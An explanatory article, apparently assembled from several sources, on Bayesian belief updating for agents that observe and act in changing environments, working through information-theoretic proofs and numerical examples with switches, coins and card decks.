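# Limits of Bayesian conditioning for agents that predict and act in changing environments

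## What is a Bayesian agent, and how is its information measured?

Bayesian conditioning is a rule for learning from evidence. A person who follows it starts with a probability for each possibility. After making an observation, they replace each probability with the one they had already assigned to that possibility, conditional on that observation. Most textbook examples involve things that don't change while someone learns about them, such as the bias of a coin. Animals, people and machines also have to learn about things that change, and they cause some of those changes.

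*Update Then Forget* (royf, 2013), a post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence, claims that a Bayesian update "needs never lose information". It adds that in a dynamic world updating is only half of what the agent does. In the other half, the agent acts and predicts the result, and there it may lose information, in a sense that needs careful definition. The post comes late in a series that began with *Reinforcement Learning* and that treats the agent as a reinforcement learner, a system that a designer judges by the rewards its actions bring. The claim concerns an ideal agent, which royf, replying to a reader, said was of theoretical interest even if nobody could build one.

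### The cycle of agent and world

The model divides everything into an agent and its world, and time into steps. At time t, the world is in some state Wₜ. The agent receives an observation Oₜ, which depends on the world state, usually with noise, and its memory state changes from Mₜ₋₁ to Mₜ. The agent then takes an action Aₜ, and the world moves to state Wₜ₊₁. For a poker player, the world state includes the order of the deck, the other players' cards and their temperaments. The observation is the face-up cards and the bets, the memory state is whatever the player keeps in mind, and the action might be a bet or a shuffle.

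*How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, another post in the series, defines the state of a system as everything one needs to know about its past to compute its future. In classical mechanics, as a commenter on that post noted, the positions of all the particles alone do not make up a state, because the future also depends on their velocities. A world state can therefore contain much that the agent never sees.

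Each turn of the cycle has two half-steps. In the update step the world stands still and the agent changes, taking in Oₜ and revising its memory. In the prediction step the world changes, partly because of what the agent did, and the agent works out what to expect from its model of that change. royf is firm that the prediction step leaves the agent's memory untouched. Mₜ is the same before and after it, and the only difference is how much Mₜ reveals about a world that has moved. (A program may do the arithmetic of prediction straight away or put it off until the next observation arrives. The answer is the same.)

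A doctoral thesis by Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, sets out this cycle formally with four conditional probabilities:

- σ(Oₜ | Wₜ), the chance of each observation in a given world state;
- q(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ), the chance of each new memory state, given the old one and the observation;
- π(Aₜ | Mₜ), the chance of each action in a given memory state;
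- p(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Aₜ), the chance of each next world state, given the present one and the action.

Wₜ does not appear in q, so the world can affect the agent's memory only through the senses. It does not appear in π either, so the agent can act only on what it has somehow taken in.

### Inference policy and action policy

An agent's designer can choose q and π, but not σ and p, which the sensors and physics determine. royf (2012), in *The Bayesian Agent*, calls q the inference policy and π the action policy. (Fox also calls q the inference policy, but calls π the control policy.) An inference policy can ignore observations altogether, as a rock's nearly does. It can also keep only the latest observation. An LED, for example, lights up when there is a voltage across it, whatever the voltage was a second earlier. A Bayesian agent, in royf's sense, is one whose inference policy extracts all the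 information about the world that its observations contain.

Reinforcement learning is usually described with only one policy, which chooses actions. A LessWrong *Book Review* of Sutton and Barto's textbook describes the field as the study of the best actions (policy) to take in a given environment (states) for the greatest long-term reward. This description is enough when the agent can see the state. Fox treats this as a special case, called a Markov decision process, in which the observation contains the whole world state and the agent has nothing to infer. When the agent sees only part of the state, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent must then choose actions based on its memory, known in reinforcement learning as the agent state. Fox describes the Bayesian inference policy as the standard in the field, and royf adds that researchers take this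 policy so much for granted that they do not distinguish the agent's memory from its Bayesian belief.

Fox defines a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, as a function of the world state and the action. The cost does not depend on the agent's memory, so knowledge can reduce it only by changing what the agent does. The designer wants a low total cost over time, often with a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight. Fox interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process ends. With γ = 0.99, the expected lifetime is 100 steps, and costs far beyond that have little weight.

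Having two policies lets one ask how well an agent keeps track of the world without first settling what it wants. The claim about Bayesian updates is of this kind because it concerns only q, and it would hold even for an agent with no rewards.

### Belief, and how to compute it

Everything an agent could know about the world through its senses is in its observable history, the list O₁, O₂, …, Oₜ. Storing the whole list is impractical because it grows without limit and the number of possible lists grows exponentially. With only two possible observations per step, there are more than a million possible histories after twenty steps, and the action policy would need an entry for each. So royf looks for a compression that keeps all the history's information about the world and that the agent can compute at each step from its previous memory state and the new observation.

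The belief does this. An agent's belief Bₜ is the probability distribution over the current world state given everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a Bayesian agent is one whose memory state is its belief, Mₜ = Bₜ. Two formulas keep it up to date. Let B′ₜ be the belief about Wₜ just before the observation at time t arrives. The update step is Bayes' theorem:

Bₜ(w) = σ(Oₜ | w) · B′ₜ(w) / Σᵥ σ(Oₜ | v) · B′ₜ(v)

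For each world state w, the agent multiplies the probability it had by the chance that w would produce this observation. The denominator adds up the same products over all states v, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. This is conditioning. The prediction step then carries the result through the model of change:

B′ₜ₊₁(w) = Σᵥ p(w | v, Aₜ) · Bₜ(v)

For each state v that the world might be in now, the agent multiplies the probability that v turns into w after action Aₜ by its current probability for v.

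For example, an agent might track which side of a coin under a cup is facing up. A sensor reports the side and is right 80% of the time. Between reports, somebody jostles the table, which turns the coin over with probability 10%. The agent starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and needs to store only its current probability, not past reports. When the sensor reports heads, the update step raises the probability of heads to 0.8. After the table is jostled, the prediction step lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second report of heads raises it to about 0.92.

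royf's own version of the prediction formula differs slightly. It averages over the actions that the policy π might have picked, because his belief is conditional on the observations alone. An agent that knows which action it took can put that action straight in, as above, and where the policy never randomises the two versions agree.

Both formulas use σ and p, but Richard Kennaway, commenting on *The Bayesian Agent*, objected that an agent as royf describes it has only its observations. royf largely conceded this, replying that the designer builds the model in and the agent need not be aware of it. For example, gravity on Mars is known before launch, so engineers can design a rover around it. The wind speed at the landing site is not known, so it becomes part of the hidden world state, while general expectations about wind, such as how fast it tends to change, go into p. Designers commonly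 treat what they don't know about the world as something for the agent to have beliefs about, but the agent still needs a starting point.

Another reader illustrated that dependence with a bowl of red and white jellybeans from which someone draws three beans, all red. If the bowl began with ten of each colour, the chance that the next bean is red falls from 1/2 to 7/17. If a monkey filled it by picking each bean's colour at random with equal chances, the chance stays at 1/2. If the proportion of red beans was wholly unknown, it rises to 4/5. The same evidence can lower the probability, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the prior, which is the set of probabilities held before looking. royf accepted that no prior is uniquely justified, and claimed only that a given prior and set of observations determine exactly one Bayesian belief.

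Exact beliefs can also require an enormous number of probabilities. The commenter timtyler called assigning a probability to every possible world state "incredibly inefficient and wasteful", which is a fair criticism for anything of realistic size. A shuffled deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and an exact belief about the deck generally needs a probability for each one. The Bayesian agent is therefore a standard for evaluating real agents rather than a practical design for building them.

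### Measuring what an agent knows

To say that an agent loses or keeps information one needs a quantity, and royf takes his from Claude Shannon's information theory. It starts with entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σₓ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, the suit of a randomly drawn card has 2 bits, and the order of a well-shuffled deck has about 226. If an agent assigns probability 0.8 to heads, the coin flip has only 0.72 bits.

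Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. The colour of a card carries 1 bit about its suit, since it cuts four suits to two. The first sensor report in the coin example carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the coin. The quantity is symmetric, so the suit carries just as much information about the colour as the colour does about the suit, and it is never negative.

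Mutual information describes the average effect of an observation, so a single observation can still leave an agent less certain than before. After the table has shaken, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.74, which is an entropy of 0.83 bits. If the sensor now reports heads, the entropy drops to 0.40 bits. If it reports tails, the probability of heads falls to 0.42 and the entropy rises to 0.98 bits. The agent expects a report of heads with probability 0.644 and a report of tails with probability 0.356. Weighted by these probabilities, the average entropy after the report is 0.61 bits, which is below the original 0.83.

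Information is also always about a particular variable, so the amount a player gains is undefined until that variable is specified. Turning over the top card of a shuffled 52-card deck gives 5.7 bits about the top card, 0.03 bits about the bottom card (which cannot be the same card), and none about a coin tossed in the next room.

How much a fact improves an agent's predictions also depends on what the agent already knows. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* describes a narrator on his way to a meeting with a presentation on his laptop. His partner does not remember him copying the file. For her, the past and the future have mutual information, because learning that he had copied it would let her predict the meeting much better. Once she opens the laptop and sees the file, knowing who put it there makes no difference to her predictions, because the laptop's present state already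 contains all the information the past could provide about the meeting.

A statistic is any function of the data, and a sufficient statistic is one that keeps all the data's information about a stated variable. For ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, and the order of the tosses adds no information about it. The number of heads is not sufficient for whether the first toss came up heads, so here too the variable has to be named. A sufficient statistic is minimal if nothing more can be removed from it without losing some of that information. royf states that the belief Bₜ is a minimal sufficient statistic of the observable history for the world state Wₜ.

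The data processing inequality states that if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing Y can preserve or lose information about X but cannot add any. Suppose a friend reads the coin sensor and passes the report down a telephone line that reverses one message in ten. The friend has 0.28 bits of information about the coin and the listener has 0.17, and nothing the listener does with the message can raise that figure above 0.28.

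With these definitions the claim that a Bayesian update need never lose information becomes an inequality:

I(Wₜ; Mₜ) ≥ I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁)

After an exact update, the agent's memory contains, on average, at least as much information about the present world state as it did before. Both sides of this inequality measure information about the same state, Wₜ, so it sets no lower bound on how much information the memory Mₜ contains about the next state, Wₜ₊₁.

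## Why can a Bayesian update never lose information about the world?

An exact belief keeps everything that the old memory and the new observation together reveal about the present world state. The two together can't reveal less than the old memory does alone. In symbols,

I(Wₜ; Mₜ) = I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ) ≥ I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁)

The middle term is the information that somebody would have who could see both the agent's old memory and the new observation.

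### The proof

The equality holds because the agent's new memory is the belief it forms by combining the new observation with a prediction of the present state based on its old memory.

Different histories can lead to the same belief. Suppose a switch never moves and an agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to its being on. One reading of "on" and one of "off", in either order, bring the agent back to 0.5. Histories that lead to the same belief support the same probability for every world state, so knowing which one occurred would not help anyone guess the state. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic of the old memory and the new observation, and the first two terms are equal.

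The inequality follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ) = I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁) + I(Wₜ; Oₜ | Mₜ₋₁)

The last term is the average information about the world that the observation adds beyond the old memory. Like any mutual information, it is never negative. It is zero if the sensor is broken and its readings are unrelated to the world, so the update leaves the agent's beliefs about the world unchanged.

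Every inference policy computes the new memory from the old memory and the observation, so by the data processing inequality, the new memory can't contain more information about the world than those two contain together. A Bayesian update keeps all of that information. Other policies may keep less, and some lose information that the agent already had.

The proof requires the old memory to be an exact belief, the calculation to be exact, and the agent's model to give the true probability of each change and each sensor reading. It also requires the reading to depend only on the world state, not directly on the agent's memory.

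### How much an update gains

The gain from an update is I(Wₜ; Oₜ | Mₜ₋₁), and royf gives a way to interpret it. Define the surprise of an event with probability P as −log₂ P. A fair die that lands on 4 produces 2.6 bits of surprise, and a certain event produces none. The gain is then a difference between two averages:

gain = E[−log₂ P(Oₜ | Mₜ₋₁)] − E[−log₂ σ(Oₜ | Wₜ)]

The average information an agent gains from an update equals its expected surprise at the observation minus the expected surprise of an observer who already knows the world state.

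In royf's example, a person has two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 70% of the time, and tosses one without knowing which it is. They expect heads with probability 0.6, so their average surprise is 0.971 bits. If they knew which coin it was, their average surprise would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.881 bits for the loaded one, or 0.941 bits over both. The difference, about 0.030 bits, is how much they learn on average from one toss about which coin it is, and the rest of the surprise comes from the randomness of the toss itself.

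royf adds that the person is slightly "undersurprised" by the fair coin, since 0.971 is less than 1. This comparison is mistaken, because 0.971 is an average over both coins. When the coin is in fact fair, heads and tails each come up half the time, and the person's average surprise is 1.029 bits against the informed observer's 1. For the loaded coin the figures are 0.912 and 0.881. The excess is positive in both cases, and it can never be negative for any world state, because predicting with the wrong probabilities always costs more surprise on average than predicting with the right ones. This is a second way to prove that the average gain can't be negative.

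A very surprising observation may carry no information about the world. If everyone knows that a die is fair, each roll gives informed and uninformed observers the same 2.6 bits of surprise, and nobody learns anything about the die. The information gained also depends on how the world state is defined. In the coin example, the world state is the identity of the coin, and the toss is noise in the observation. If the world state included the result of the toss, the informed observer would have no surprise, and the person would gain the full 0.971 bits.

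### A switch and an unreliable sensor

The word "never" in the claim applies to averages, since a single reading can leave an agent less certain, as it did with the coin under the cup. The same numbers, set out case by case, also show which readings mislead the agent. A hidden switch is on or off. An agent believes that it is on with probability 0.74, and a sensor reads its position correctly 80% of the time. Four things can happen:

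| Switch | Reading | Chance | Agent's probability for the true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.592 | rises from 0.74 to 0.919 |
| on | off | 0.148 | falls from 0.74 to 0.416 |
| off | on | 0.052 | falls from 0.26 to 0.081 |
| off | off | 0.208 | rises from 0.26 to 0.584 |

The probability of each case is the probability of the switch position times the probability of the reading given that position. For a switch that is on and a reading of "on", this is 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592. The total probability of an "on" reading is 0.592 + 0.052 = 0.644, so after one the agent's probability that the switch is on is 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.919. After an "off" reading, it is 0.148 / 0.356 = 0.416.

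As with the coin, the agent's entropy falls on average, from 0.827 to 0.609 bits, although a reading that disagrees with its expectation raises it to 0.979. The expected gain is therefore about 0.22 bits. The surprise formula also gives about 0.22, the difference between the agent's expected surprise at the reading (0.939 bits) and that of an observer who knew the switch position (0.722 bits).

An agent's belief can become more accurate even as its uncertainty rises. When the switch is off and the sensor correctly reads "off", the agent's entropy rises because it had been fairly confident that the switch was on, but its probability for the truth more than doubles. In the two cases where the sensor errs, which together have a 20% chance, an exact Bayesian update lowers the agent's probability for the truth.

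Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure of information to experiments, to help design studies meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. He proved that an experiment is informative on average if the probabilities of its results depend on the quantity under study. He also noted that a surprising result can leave the experimenter less sure than before.

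Information gain averaged over all possible results is never negative, but the gain from one particular result can be, and the two are easy to confuse. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) describes how a colleague asked on Twitter whether information gain must shrink with each new example during Bayesian learning. Gureckis, who had studied such models for years, took the question to be whether the gain can ever be negative and replied that it can't, which contradicted a table in one of his own papers. He traces the confusion to terminology. In information theory, "information gain" usually means the average, while cognitive scientists often use it for the change after one particular result.

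Gureckis adds that the average uses the agent's own prior probabilities. Suppose the switch is actually off. The sensor's readings will then usually conflict with the agent's belief, and the average entropy after a reading is 0.864 bits, higher than the original 0.827. The average over both states of the switch still falls because the agent gives "off" only a 26% chance. If switches like this one were off far more often than the agent supposed, its uncertainty could rise on average in practice.

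Whether a single result can widen a belief depends on the kind of belief. The blog post *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* compares two standard models, using variance, a measure of spread, instead of entropy. In the first, someone estimates an unknown average from measurements whose errors follow a bell curve of known width, and their prior is also a bell curve. Each measurement narrows the belief by an amount that doesn't depend on the measured value. In the second, someone estimates a success rate, and their prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which behave roughly like counts of earlier successes and failures. With a = 1 and b = 10, the estimated rate is 9% and the standard deviation is 8.3 percentage points. One success raises the estimate to 17% and the standard deviation to 10.3 points. One failure, which is much more likely, lowers the standard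 deviation to 7.7 points. A commenter on the post says that, in general, a small update widens the belief when the unexpected result shifts the estimate towards the belief's longer tail.

A Bayesian update also conserves information in another sense, which holds for every single reading. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treats inference as a process whose inputs are the prior and the likelihood, which is the chance of the data under each hypothesis. Its outputs are the new belief and the overall probability of the data. He measures the information in each by an average logarithm and shows that only Bayes' theorem makes the information in the outputs exactly equal the information in the inputs. For the switch, when the reading is "off", the inputs for the "on" position multiply to 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148, and the outputs to 0.416 × 0.356 = 0.148. This balance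 holds even though the reading raised the agent's entropy, so Zellner's conservation doesn't mean that the agent becomes more certain.

The statisticians who commented on Zellner's article disagreed about how much he had shown. José Bernardo objected to treating a likelihood as an amount of information, and asked "information about what?". Solomon Kullback pointed out that the result follows directly from the well-known fact that a certain measure of divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. Both points are good reasons not to rely much on Zellner's principle as an independent argument for Bayes' theorem. Zellner defended his longer proof by arguing that it can be adapted, for example by giving the prior and the data different weights, in which case the best rule is no longer Bayes' theorem.

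### When a true observation makes beliefs less accurate

Some readings mislead the agent about the switch because the sensor makes errors. But even without sensor errors, conditioning on a truth can lower accuracy, at least on some measures. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis made this point in 2016, and the blog post *Decreasing accuracy through learning* adapts one of their examples.

Suppose an agent gives three possible worlds the probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the first is the actual one. The agent then correctly learns that the third is not actual, and conditioning raises the probabilities of the first two to 0.2 and 0.8. We can measure the inaccuracy of the agent's beliefs using every proposition about which world is actual, such as "it is the first or the third". Each proposition has a truth value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the inaccuracy is the sum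 of the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and these values. It rises from 2.44 to 2.56 after the agent conditions. Conditioning doubled the probabilities of both remaining worlds, which added 0.1 to the probability of the actual world and 0.4 to that of the second, which is not actual.

Some other measures of inaccuracy, such as surprise, depend only on the probability of the actual world. Conditioning on a truth can never increase them, because it removes false possibilities and raises the probability of all the rest in proportion. In the switch example, the reading "off" lowers the probability that the switch is on, but it raises the probability of the full situation "switch on, reading off" from 0.148 to 0.416. The agent loses accuracy only about the switch's position, which is what the belief is meant to track.

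Many philosophers who want to derive the rules of probability from accuracy can't simply switch to a measure that depends only on the probability assigned to the actual world. Such a measure gives a coherent set of probabilities the same score as an incoherent one that assigns the same probabilities to individual worlds. The post's author suspects that the problem would disappear if all worlds started out equally probable, but he rejects that solution because an agent with such a prior could not learn from experience. He leans towards blaming the measures instead.

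A commenter on the post replied that misleading truths are unavoidable. Suppose a billion people take a safe drug, and a random sample of 100,000 of them happens to consist entirely of people who died within a week. This is astronomically unlikely but possible, since about 200,000 of any billion people die in a given week. Anyone who learned this true result would rationally conclude that the drug was deadly, and would be worse off for having learned it.

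The reply is persuasive, and the average result holds even on the squared-distance measure. Suppose the agent with three worlds is about to learn whether the third is actual. By its own probabilities, its expected inaccuracy is 1.16 before it finds out and 0.32 afterwards. Learning increased inaccuracy in the case where the first world was actual, and the agent gave that a 10% chance.

### What conditioning discards

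A Bayesian update keeps information about the present world state, but it doesn't keep the observations. As royf points out, once the agent has compressed an observation into its belief, it can't recover the explicit value. The agent whose readings of "on" and "off" cancelled out gives a probability of 0.5 that the switch is on, the same as if it had never looked. This belief keeps everything the readings showed about where the switch is, but not how many readings the agent took or whether the sensor contradicts itself.

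Nancy Lebovitz, commenting on royf's post, suggested that human memories are often hard to reach rather than lost, and that people re-examine them when they have to make a major change in their views. An agent that stores only its belief could not do this, because it keeps no record of its past observations.

Conditioning can also erase part of a belief. Suppose an agent thinks a parcel is in London with probability 0.5, Paris with 0.3 and Rome with 0.2. If it receives a message that the parcel is in London and conditions on that, the probabilities of Paris and Rome go to zero. The agent's belief no longer records that it had thought Paris one and a half times as likely as Rome, and an agent that had favoured Rome would now have the same belief. Further conditioning cannot raise either probability again, because zero times any likelihood is zero. This does no harm if the parcel is in London,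 but it is a serious problem if the message was wrong.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a softer rule for evidence that falls short of certainty. According to the essay *Radical Probabilism*, he seemed uncomfortable with raising anything to 100%. Under his rule, experience moves the probability of E to some new value q, and everything else follows in proportion:

P_new(A) = q · P(A | E) + (1 − q) · P(A | not E)

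If a smudged label raises the probability of London to 0.9, Paris gets 0.06 and Rome 0.04, so Paris is still 1.5 times as likely as Rome. If the agent later decides that the label was worthless, it can recover its original belief exactly by moving London back to 0.5, but it has to remember that figure because the new belief doesn't contain it. When q = 1, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning, and the agent can no longer recover its original belief this way.

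Ordinary conditioning on a noisy reading is reversible in the same sense, as far as the world state is concerned. After the reading "off", the agent's probabilities for the switch are 0.416 and 0.584. Dividing them by the likelihoods 0.2 and 0.8 and rescaling gives 0.74 and 0.26 again, so an agent that remembers the reading can undo the update. It could not do this after a reading from a perfect sensor, which would have set one of the probabilities to zero.

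Reversing an update is only one way to remove information from a belief. The essay *How to Throw Away Information* considers an agent that has seen two coin flips, each 0 or 1, and wants to delete everything it knows about their sum while keeping as much else as it can. Bayes' rule has no operation for this. The flips contain 2 bits of information and their sum contains 1.5, which should leave half a bit to keep. No deterministic rule from what the agent saw to what it then believes can keep any of that half bit, but a randomised rule can. If the flips differ, the agent records which coin showed 1. If they match, it records one of the coins at random. The record contains no information about the sum and half a bit about the flips.

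### Learners that do not forget

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exact Bayesian learner does not forget. This sounds much like royf's earlier conclusion, but the paper defines forgetting in terms of the learner's predictions about all future data, not the world state.

In the test, the learner draws an imaginary observation from its own predictions and updates on it as if it were real. This observation contains no new information, because it came from what the learner already believed. It may shift the predictions, but averaged over all the observations the learner might have imagined, the predictions should stay the same. Sanati and colleagues call a learner self-consistent if they do. If they don't, the update has destroyed something the learner knew. The full test allows any number k of imaginary updates in a row, and the learner's propensity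 to forget is the distance between its original predictions and the average of its predictions after those updates.

The agent with the switch passes this test as long as the switch doesn't change. It expects a reading of "on" with probability 0.644 and "off" with probability 0.356, so its average later belief that the switch is on is 0.644 × 0.919 + 0.356 × 0.416 = 0.74, the same as its current belief. A learner that trusted only its latest reading would move to 0.8 or 0.2, for an average of 0.59. It fails the test because each new reading makes it discard the earlier evidence that had brought its belief to 0.74.

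Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the data, then divides by the overall probability of the data. The test weights each imaginary result by this same overall probability, which cancels the division and leaves the prior times the likelihood. Because the likelihoods under any one hypothesis sum to 1 over all possible data, the total is the prior again. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of steps. An exact Bayesian's predictions are therefore a martingale, meaning that their expected future value always equals their present value.

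Sanati and colleagues prove their theorem under five assumptions. The learner must update exactly by Bayes' theorem, with no randomness. Its predictions must be an average of a set of hypotheses' predictions, weighted by its current beliefs. Its past states may influence its predictions only through its current state. The last two assumptions are technical ones, that the overall probability of the data exists and is finite and that the order of integration can be changed. Common approximations to Bayesian inference violate the first assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. Sanati and colleagues speculate that cruder approximations forget more, and they report that all the neural networks in their experiments forgot to some degree.

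The theorem shows that an exact Bayesian learner can change its parameters with nearly every observation without forgetting anything, contrary to the common idea that a machine learning system forgets whenever its stored parameters change. Being surprised by an observation doesn't mean a learner has forgotten something either. If a fair coin lands heads ten times and then tails, the tails may surprise the learner, but its predictions had already allowed for tails.

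The test uses only data that the learner imagines, so it never compares the learner's beliefs with the world. A learner with badly mistaken beliefs can pass, and so can one that never updates. Sanati and colleagues accept the second result because a learner that has learned nothing has nothing to forget. By royf's measure, such a learner also loses no information during an update, but it gains none either, whereas a Bayesian gains all the information the observation offers.

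A learner can even pass the self-consistency test while discarding information about the world. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and one sensor reading moves a learner's probability of "on" to either 0.8 or 0.2, which gives it 0.28 bits about the switch. The learner then becomes certain of one answer at random. From 0.8, it becomes certain of "on" with probability 0.8 and certain of "off" with probability 0.2, and from 0.2 it does the reverse. Its average predictions haven't changed, so it is self-consistent. But the answer it is now certain of is right only 68% of the time, and its memory contains 0.10 bits about the switch. royf's inequality reflects this loss because it compares memory with the actual state of the world.

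The theorem also has no prediction step. A hypothesis may describe a changing world, but the hypothesis itself stays the same between observations, so the learner's beliefs are always about the same thing. In royf's cycle, the agent has to use its belief about Wₜ to form a belief about Wₜ₊₁.

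## What happens to an agent's knowledge when the world changes?

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reads "on". The agent's probability of "on" rises to 0.8. Before the next reading, the switch has a 10% chance of flipping, which lowers the probability to 0.74. A reading of "off" would have led to the same figures for "off". The reading gave the agent 0.278 bits of information about the switch's position. After the possible flip, the agent's memory contains only 0.173 bits about the new position.

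The unchanged memory still contains 0.278 bits about where the switch was at the time of the reading, but the switch may have moved since. Forgetting is different because it changes the memory. An agent that had erased the reading would know nothing about where the switch was then or where it is now.

As long as the agent leaves the switch alone, its memory is related to the new position only through the old one. By the data processing inequality, the memory can't contain more information about the new position than about the old. The change has the same effect as the telephone line that reverses one message in ten. If no more readings arrive, the information falls from 0.173 bits after the first change to 0.028 after five and 0.003 after ten. A second reading after the first change raises the information from 0.173 to 0.391 bits on average.

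A change in the world can make an agent more certain while reducing the mutual information between its memory and the world, because mutual information measures only what the memory adds to the agent's model. Suppose the agent knows that a timer always turns a switch off at midnight. After midnight, it is certain that the switch is off, but its memory contains no information about the switch's position, since anyone who knew about the timer would be equally certain without having looked.

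### Shuffling a deck and stacking it

royf illustrates the loss with poker. Over one hand, a player might learn 50 bits about the deck from the cards on the table, the bets and the showdown, when the remaining players reveal their cards. Then the player shuffles. The new order has nothing to do with the old one, so at least 40 of those bits are no longer about anything in the present world. The only ones that remain useful are the two or three that concern the opponent's personality.

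A Bayesian agent discards information that a change in the world has made useless when it next updates. For example, after a thorough shuffle of a deck of cards, every order is equally probable, whatever a player saw in the last hand. Two players who saw different cards therefore start the next hand with the same belief about the deck, and once they update on new cards, their memories no longer record the difference. This is consistent with the rule that an update never loses information about the present state, because the discarded information was about a past state.

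An obvious measure of the loss is the information the memory contained about the old state minus the information it contains about the new one:

I(Wₜ; Mₜ) − I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ)

For the switch, this gives 0.278 − 0.173 = 0.105 bits. But royf points out that the formula fails when the agent causes the change. A card sharp who only pretends to shuffle might start with 50 bits of information about the deck's order and end with 100 bits about a new order that he chose himself. The formula then gives a loss of −50 bits, although everything he knew about the old order is now useless.

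The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a switch. Suppose the agent has 0.278 bits of information about the switch's position. It has also tossed a fair coin to decide where to set the switch, and it remembers the result. After setting the switch, it has a full bit of information about the new position. The formula gives 0.278 − 1 = −0.722 bits, even though the agent's old evidence about the switch is now useless.

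royf's solution is to count what the memory contains about the action as well:

loss = I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ) − I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ)

Before the agent sets the switch, its memory contains 0.278 bits about the current position and 1 bit about the coming action. Afterwards it has 1 bit about the new position, so the loss is the 0.278 bits it had about the old position. If the card sharp's plan is independent of the old order and fixes 100 bits of the new one, he starts with 150 bits and loses the 50 about the old order.

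This loss can never be negative. The chain rule counts the memory's information about the old state, the action and the new state together, and it gives the same total in either order:

I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ) + I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ | Wₜ, Aₜ) = I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ) + I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ | Wₜ₊₁)

The second term is zero, because the agent's memory can affect the next state only through its action. What remains is

loss = I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ | Wₜ₊₁) ≥ 0

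The loss is therefore how much more someone who already knew the new state could learn about the old state and the action by reading the agent's memory.

The agent loses no information when the change is reversible, meaning that each new state could have come from only one old state and one action. For example, when a switch flips with certainty at every step, the agent's probability of "on" goes from 0.8 to 0.2, but its information stays at 0.278 bits. Similarly, a player who knows exactly how a machine rearranges a deck can apply the rearrangement to everything he knew about the order of the cards. The loss is also zero if the agent had no information to lose, as when a player shuffles a deck he has never seen.

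The new state has to reveal both the old state and the action. In Fox's example, a light that is on now is more likely to have been off before if the agent touched the switch. Suppose an agent that has never seen a lamp tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button that reverses it. The agent starts with 1 bit of information about its action and ends with none about the lamp, so it loses 1 bit. It does so even though the change looks reversible, since anyone who knew whether the agent pressed the button could work out the lamp's old state from the new one.

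royf's measure even counts details of an action that make no difference to the world. If the agent hums one of two tunes while it leaves the switch alone, the bit that records which tune it hummed counts as lost. royf takes this as a reason not to plan actions in more detail than will affect the world, which is sensible advice, but it means that the quantity isn't purely a loss of knowledge about the world.

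Changes in everyday life are rarely reversible, which royf attributes to thermodynamics. People and machines track large-scale states, such as the order of a deck or the temperature of a room, and many different ones can lead to the same later state.

The simpler formula is adequate when the agent can't influence what it tracks. In *The thermodynamics of prediction*, Susanne Still, David Sivak and colleagues (2012) assume this for physical systems, such as molecules, that respond to a randomly changing signal in surroundings at a constant temperature. They call the difference between the two terms nonpredictive information, or "useless nostalgia", and prove that it is proportional to the average work that the system wastes as heat when the signal changes. A molecule that lost the switch's 0.105 bits at room temperature would waste about 0.0018 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 0.5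 electronvolts that molecular machines get from one molecule of ATP, their usual fuel. This loss is small, but it means that a system with any memory of its surroundings must also predict them to waste as little energy as possible.

### How gains and losses balance

An agent observing a changing world gains information each time it updates and loses some each time the world changes. The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a quantity that changes randomly, lets one calculate both amounts exactly. It applies when the next state is a fixed multiple of the present one plus random noise, each observation is the state plus more noise, and both kinds of noise follow bell curves.

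*Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for this system and uses it to study agents with limited memory. Suppose the state shrinks to 0.95 of its value at each step and then receives noise with variance 1, and the sensor's noise also has variance 1. Without sensor readings, the state's distribution settles into a bell curve around zero with variance 1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.26.

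The agent's belief is a bell curve too, and its variance V follows two rules:

- after an observation, V becomes V / (V + 1);
- after a change, V becomes 0.9025 × V + 1, where 0.9025 is 0.95².

As with the earlier bell-curve measurements, the width of the belief doesn't depend on the values that the sensor showed. The memory's information about the state is ½ log₂(10.26 / V). An agent that starts with no readings goes through these stages:

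| Reading | Bits before it | Bits after it | Bits lost at the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| second | 1.25 | 1.99 | 0.65 |
| third | 1.35 | 2.03 | 0.67 |
| in the long run | 1.36 | 2.04 | 0.67 |

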